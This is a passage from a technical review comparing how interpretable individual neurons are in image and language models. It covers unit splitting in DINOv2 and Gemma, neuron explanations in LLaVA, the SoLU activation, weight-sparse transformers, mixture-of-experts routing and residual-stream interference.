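A vision transformer can match a convolutional network on the forced-choice test and still have many mixed units. Bağcı and colleagues found such units in the last layer of DINOv2 using DUNE, which splits a unit according to which inputs drive it. In one set of runs, DUNE divided 673 of the layer's 768 units (88%) into two or more subunits.

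Splitting also made the units easier to describe. A prediction based on one concept had an average correlation of 0.105 with a unit's activations before the split and 0.341 with a subunit's activations after it. Dividing each unit's weights into random groups worked much less well, so having more units doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

However, the 88% refers to the 768 coordinates of the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The neurons, in the sense used here, are the 3,072 hidden coordinates that feed into them, so the 88% does not estimate how many MLP neurons are polysemantic. There is little reason to expect each coordinate of a vector added to the residual stream to have one meaning. The low starting score of 0.105 is consistent with this, since Oikarinen and Weng also found low scores for residual stream coordinates in a different vision transformer. The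 number of splits also depends on the clustering settings.

Bağcı and colleagues used the same procedure on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, again splitting the outputs of MLP layers. One Gemma unit responded both to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. Their subunits responded more narrowly, for example to text about music releases or cell biology.

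A third Gemma unit responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Yet it scored 0.93 on a test in which a model writes an explanation of the unit's activity and then uses it to predict whether the unit will be active on new examples.

The three Gemma units split into 24, 19 and 24 subunits, while the illustrated DINOv2 units have between one and eight. This difference partly reflects how the method was set up. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted its settings to match the size of the autoencoders they were comparing the method with, which had 25 times as many features as the original layer in the language experiments and usually 8 times as many in the vision experiments.

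The scores for the two kinds of model also came from different tests. For the language models, DUNE's ranking depended heavily on how strong an activation had to be to count as active. This seemed to matter less for vision, where DUNE did well on a test that included weak activations. If a common test showed the same difference, that would suggest that language units are especially hard to interpret when they fire weakly. The present evidence can't establish this, because the metrics, training tasks and layer widths changed along with the data.

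### One transformer that reads pictures and text

Vision-language models offer a closer comparison, because the same MLP layers process both image patches and text tokens. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* examines the 352,256 neurons of LLaVA 1.5, using 23,000 photographs with detailed written descriptions. LLaVA 1.5 is a language model with an image encoder that turns patches into vectors the language model takes as input.

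For each neuron, the researchers looked at the 50 image-and-text pairs that activated it most strongly. They counted a pair as visual if more than four image patches but no more than two text tokens passed an activation threshold, and used similar rules to count pairs as text or as both. For about 5% of the neurons, at least 80% of the pairs were visual. Another 14% were text neurons by the same standard, and 6% responded to both. Many others had no clear preference.

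GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for 800 neurons of each type, and the researchers measured how well simulated activations matched the real ones. They repeated the experiment on InternVL 2.5, another vision-language model. As a baseline, they had GPT-4o write explanations from five randomly chosen pairs instead of five that strongly activated the neuron.

| Model | Neurons | Explained from strong examples | Explained from random examples |
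|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Visual | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Text | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Both | 0.185 | 0.154 |

The text neurons scored higher in both models, the opposite of the gap between InceptionV1 and GPT-2. This isn't strong evidence that image data don't make neurons clearer, because the test used very different simulators for pictures and text and may have been harder for one than the other.

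GPT-4o predicted each text token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. It couldn't locate things in a picture precisely enough to do the same for patches, so the researchers used Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines the objects named in a phrase. They gave every patch inside the outline a predicted activation of 1 and every other patch 0.

Predicting only 0 or 1 may lower the score only slightly. Suppose a picture has 100 patches, a lamp covers 10 of them, and a neuron fires only on those 10, with strengths spread evenly from 1 to 10. A perfect outline of the lamp would still have a correlation of 0.88 with the neuron's activations. The score can fall further if the neuron fires on only part of the object. If it fires equally on three of the ten lamp patches and nowhere else, the correlation drops to 0.53, although "lamp" is a reasonable description. The outlines can still work well for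 some neurons. One was explained as responding to groups of people, and its simulated activations scored 0.66 and 0.62 on two pictures.

On average, however, comparison with the baseline suggests that the visual scores contain little information about the neurons. Showing GPT-4o the examples that activated a neuron most raised the score for visual neurons by only 0.020 in LLaVA and 0.016 in InternVL, compared with about 0.09 for text neurons in both models. Either GPT-4o learned little from these pictures, or the outlines were too crude for a better explanation to score higher. In both cases, the low visual scores could be due to the method rather than the neurons.

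LLaVA's language model had also learned from text before it received any image vectors, so it had to fit visual information into an existing network. Those vectors came from CLIP's encoder, so LLaVA's neurons never had to detect edges or curves in raw pixels. A transformer trained on images and text from the beginning could develop quite different visual neurons.

The text was also unusually narrow, consisting of descriptions of everyday photographs with a limited range of subjects and often similar phrasing. One text neuron fired on the first word of each sentence, which is easy to describe and to predict in such text. The same neuron might look less clear in a collection that included poetry, legal documents and computer code. Although the architecture was the same, the comparison didn't match the number of concepts in ordinary text with the number in photographs.

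This model had both clear and mixed neurons for pictures and for text. One visual neuron responded consistently to lamps, and another to both people and brackets. One text neuron fired at the start of sentences, while another fired both on sentence openings such as "There are" and on words like "laptop" and "mouse". Some neurons responded to the same concept in both forms, such as a picture of doughnuts and the word "doughnuts". Scoring these neurons separately on pictures and text could allow a better comparison, but the published score for each one is the average of the two.

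### Text read by a convolutional network

The last of the four combinations of data and architecture, a convolutional network trained on text, is the least informative. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na and colleagues (2019) studied convolutional networks trained to classify or translate text. They reported that individual units respond selectively to particular morphemes (meaningful parts of words), words and phrases. They matched units with concepts by measuring each unit's response to text that repeats a concept.

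This shows that units with recognisable triggers can develop without image data, as the transformer neurons described earlier also do. A unit that responds strongly to one repeated phrase may also respond to unrelated phrases, so we can't infer from this result how many units are monosemantic. We also can't compare the result with GPT-2's explanation scores, because classification and translation are different tasks from next-token prediction and the units were tested differently. A fixed window may make it easier to trace a text neuron's response to nearby words, but measuring that advantage would require a transformer trained on the same text for the same task and scored in the same way.

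## Do activation functions and dense connections make language neurons harder to read?

Changing a language model's activation function or removing most of its connections can make its neurons easier to interpret, even when the text stays the same. In one experiment, a new activation function raised the share of neurons with a clear theme from about 35% to about 60%. But vision transformers have the same activation function and dense connections as GPT-2, and people still find their neurons fairly clear, so these results don't show that those features caused the gap between image and language models.

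### An activation function that favours single neurons

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is approximately

GELU(z) ≈ z · sigmoid(1.7z)

where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones become almost zero. InceptionV1's ReLU does much the same with a sharper corner. Both functions treat each neuron separately, whatever the other neurons are doing.

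The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues designed to make neurons more interpretable, compares each neuron with the rest of the layer:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

The fractions that multiply the inputs add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron leaves less for the others. With rounding, some examples are

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

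SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

A feature that lies along one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons keeps a quarter, even if both vectors start at the same length. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) barely changes, but (2, 2, 2, 2) shrinks to a quarter of its length. Training should therefore favor giving a feature its own neuron.

SoLU made neurons look much clearer, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Each SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

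In the blind ratings described earlier, the share of neurons with a clear theme rose from about 35% to about 60% in the four models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons from each model, the 25-point gains are nearly three standard errors each, while the 9-point gain is about one, so the largest model may not have improved at all.

Elhage and colleagues don't know why the largest model gained less. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or something about deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

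Another test used a 16-layer model with the normalisation but not SoLU. Its neurons scored about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU may be responsible for only part of the gain. This test also used only 60 neurons, too few to measure precisely how much SoLU and the normalisation each contributed.

### What the normalisation lets through

The normalisation undoes part of what SoLU does. Because it divides by the standard deviation, multiplying all the activations by the same positive number makes no difference to its output. SoLU's denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

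LN(SoLU(x)) ≈ LN( x · exp(x) )

where LN is the normalisation. The rest of the model therefore receives the same values as it would from x · exp(x), a function that treats each neuron separately. This function still favours large inputs. An input of 4 gives about 218 and an input of 1 gives about 2.7, so the ratio between them grows from 4 to about 80.

Raters looked at the activations before the normalisation, where a feature spread over many neurons produces only small activations. If no feature with its own neuron is active at the same time, the normalisation scales these small activations back up, and later layers can use them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features, some aligned with neurons and easy to see, and others hidden in small activations.

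To look for hidden features, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. He knew which examples were which when he sorted them, and this was a single neuron, but the team had the same impression of other neurons.

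Some of the rise from 35% to 60% may therefore come from hiding features where raters didn't look. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more neurons, especially in early layers. Performance also recovered when spread-out features could pass through again, which they took as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

Bills and colleagues also trained models with other activation functions, including a sparse one. OpenAI says this improved GPT-4's explanation scores, but its summary gives no figures. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) reports a larger redesign called CRATE, a language model with sparse coding built into its layers. In the best case among models with 1 to 12 layers, CRATE's neurons were 103% more interpretable than those of a similarly configured GPT-2-style model. However,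 doubling a low score can still leave most neurons poorly explained.

InceptionV1 uses ReLU and GPT-2 uses GELU, but none of these experiments isolates the difference between the two. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so the functions differ mainly in how they treat weak inputs. In the artificial clustering task discussed earlier, GELU produced more specialised neurons than ReLU, but these were less selective about which cluster activated them, so the result doesn't clearly favour either function.

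### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron has a weight for every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with nearly all of these weights held at zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero at each stage.

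They measured interpretability by the size of the circuit needed for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it well with every other component frozen at its average activation. They then counted the nonzero weights connecting those components and took the geometric mean of these counts over the tasks.

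Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model couldn't easily replace it.

The quotation mark circuit contains two neurons in the first MLP layer. One fires on any opening quotation mark, single or double, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

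These two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The task uses nine, so the others could serve other functions. When Gao and colleagues checked components on the whole range of training text, only some had exactly one meaning. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other things, though less than in dense models.

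Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. At a fixed size, sparser models predicted text less well, so a sparse model has to be larger to match a dense one. Some of the improvement in interpretability may therefore come from having more neurons to divide the features among.

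We can't learn from small circuits how many components are readable across ordinary text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for individual MLP weights. They removed one weight at a time, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mainly around speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

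To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If L_0 is the model's normal loss, L_∅ its loss without the weight and L_f its loss with the weight restored only where f applies, then

recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_∅ − L_0)

The researchers accepted a rule only if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The second condition guards against rules that miss places where the weight matters. The researchers also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all positions.

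| Model | Training text | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | Simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | Simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | A broad mixture | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All four percentages in each column refer to nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Reliable rules were about six times as common in the sparse model, and most of the rules that seemed to work in the dense model failed on new text.

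A single weight in a dense model usually has little effect, so its role is harder to measure. This is less of a concern because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering when they compared weights with similar effects. But while sparsity increases the share of remaining weights that are readable, it may not increase their number. Drori's sparse model keeps about 2% of its weights, so readable nonzero weights make up roughly 0.2% of all its weight positions, compared with 1.5% in the dense model.

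### Is a convolution sparse in the same way?

A convolutional filter also lacks most of the connections it could have, but the missing ones are all to positions outside its window. In a layer with 28 by 28 positions, a 5×5 filter reads 25 of the 784 positions, or about 3%. Within that window it can read every incoming channel, so its connections are sparse only in space.

An MLP neuron is even sparser by this measure. In GPT-2, it reads one token out of as many as 1,024, or about 0.1% of the positions, but it reads every coordinate of that token's vector. A convolutional neuron can also have more weights than an MLP neuron. A 5×5 filter reading 256 maps has 6,400 weights, four times as many as a neuron in GPT-2 XL, whose residual stream has 1,600 coordinates.

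Gao and colleagues removed connections across channels, but InceptionV1's architecture keeps them, so their result can't be credited to convolution. InceptionV1 might still have learned weights that are nearly sparse across channels. Its curve detectors come close, apart from their many small, unexplained weights. To know whether this distinguishes InceptionV1 from language models, we would need to compare how concentrated the weights are in both.

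### Using only part of a layer for each token

Another way to limit sharing is to use different neurons for different tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP layer with many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σ_i g_i · E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is zero for every expert that the router doesn't select. Two features that use different experts can't interfere inside an MLP when the router sends their tokens to different places. In small test models, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found more monosemantic representations when a smaller share of experts was active.

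Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 full-sized language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they selected the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, then tested how well a simple classifier could detect the concept from those neurons. If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept.

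Mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and the difference was largest for a single neuron. Models that used a smaller share of their experts usually scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

Having more parameters doesn't seem to explain the result. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters. But the two models aren't a controlled pair, so routing may not be the only relevant difference.

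The test also favors mixture-of-experts models, because Herbst and colleagues counted only the tokens that the router sent to the expert under test. Suppose a text contains 1,000 nouns, the router sends 100 of them to one expert, and a neuron there fires on 95. The neuron's measured detection rate for nouns would be 95%, but it would fire on only 9.5% of the nouns in the text, so "noun" would be too broad a description of what it detects.

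The other advantage is that the researchers searched every expert and layer for the best result. A model with many experts has more chances to contain a good detector, but finding one is weak evidence about the average neuron. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found a similar advantage with a single neuron, but used the same kind of filtering and selection. On a separate measure based on learned features, Mixtral did worse than a dense Llama model with a similar number of active parameters.

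Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, made each expert a single neuron. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and selects eight, and the full layer runs several pools in parallel. Each selected neuron contributes

g_i · (w_in,i · z) · w_out,i

where z is the token's vector and g_i is the neuron's score. The neuron has no activation function of its own. Adding one made the model worse, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Unlike the weight-sparse models, Schug's models performed competitively with ordinary ones for the same amount of computation.

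Something other than an activation function can therefore make individual neurons special. Here the gate selects neurons one by one, so rotating the neurons' coordinates would change what the layer computes, even though each neuron is linear.

Schug studied interpretability in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The model used similar groups of neurons for related tokens, such as different names or forms of "to be". When the story mentioned a dog, the most similar groups included some used for other animals, but the closest matches for the word "wore" had no obvious connection to it. These results concern combinations of neurons, and a readable combination can contain neurons that also belong to many unrelated combinations.

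### Does the residual stream blur the neurons?

Every MLP neuron in GPT-2 takes its input from the residual stream, which InceptionV1 lacks. The residual stream is a shared vector with no privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues expected the pressure for superposition to be even stronger in such a space.

Overlapping directions in the stream could blur a neuron even if the neuron is meant to detect only one feature. Suppose the stream contains several features, each with strength s_i along a direction d_i of length 1. A neuron whose weights match d_1 receives

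d_1 · x = s_1 + Σ_{i>1} s_i (d_1 · d_i)

so every other active feature that overlaps with d_1 changes its input. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 coordinates, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. If 50 other features of equal strength are active and their directions are random, their combined effect is typically about 26% of the signal from the neuron's own feature. Training can reduce this interference by choosing better directions or setting a threshold, so the figure is only an illustration.

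This account predicts neurons that have a clear meaning at high activations but respond to unrelated inputs at low ones. Such neurons are common in language models, but a neuron that stores several features of different strengths would look the same.

Image networks with residual connections can help test whether a residual stream makes neurons harder to interpret. In the experiments described earlier, crowd workers did about as well with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer as with InceptionV1, which has no residual connections. ResNet-50 is an imperfect test because it applies a ReLU after each addition to its stream, which gives the stream a privileged basis. The vision transformer's stream has no such step, so it is closer to GPT-2's. InceptionV1 had the highest average in the automated version of the experiments, so the residual stream may have a small effect, but the networks differ in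 many other ways.

Weight-sparse transformers also have a residual stream, and Gao and colleagues found single coordinates in it with interpretable roles, including one whose magnitude encodes how deeply a Python list is nested. Each component in these models reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. Rotating the stream would destroy this sparsity, so the coordinates are no longer arbitrary. The stream may therefore hinder interpretation mainly when every neuron connects to all of it.

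### Why a successful change need not reveal the cause

SoLU raised the share of language model neurons rated interpretable from 35% to 60%, which is most of the way to the 69% found for a sample of image neurons. The ratings used different rules, but even comparable ratings wouldn't show that the activation function caused most of the gap. InceptionV1's neurons are interpretable without SoLU, a router or learned sparsity across channels.

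Similarly, wider layers tend to have clearer neurons, but language models already have wider layers than convolutional image networks. A change can therefore make language neurons easier to read even if it doesn't undo a difference between the two kinds of network.

Vision transformers are stronger evidence about the cause, because their neurons are fairly easy to interpret despite a smooth activation function, dense connections and a residual stream. Those components therefore aren't enough to produce the gap when a network learns from photographs. They may matter more with text if language requires a model to represent many more rare features. GELU and dense connections would allow those features to share neurons, while SoLU and sparse weights would make sharing harder.
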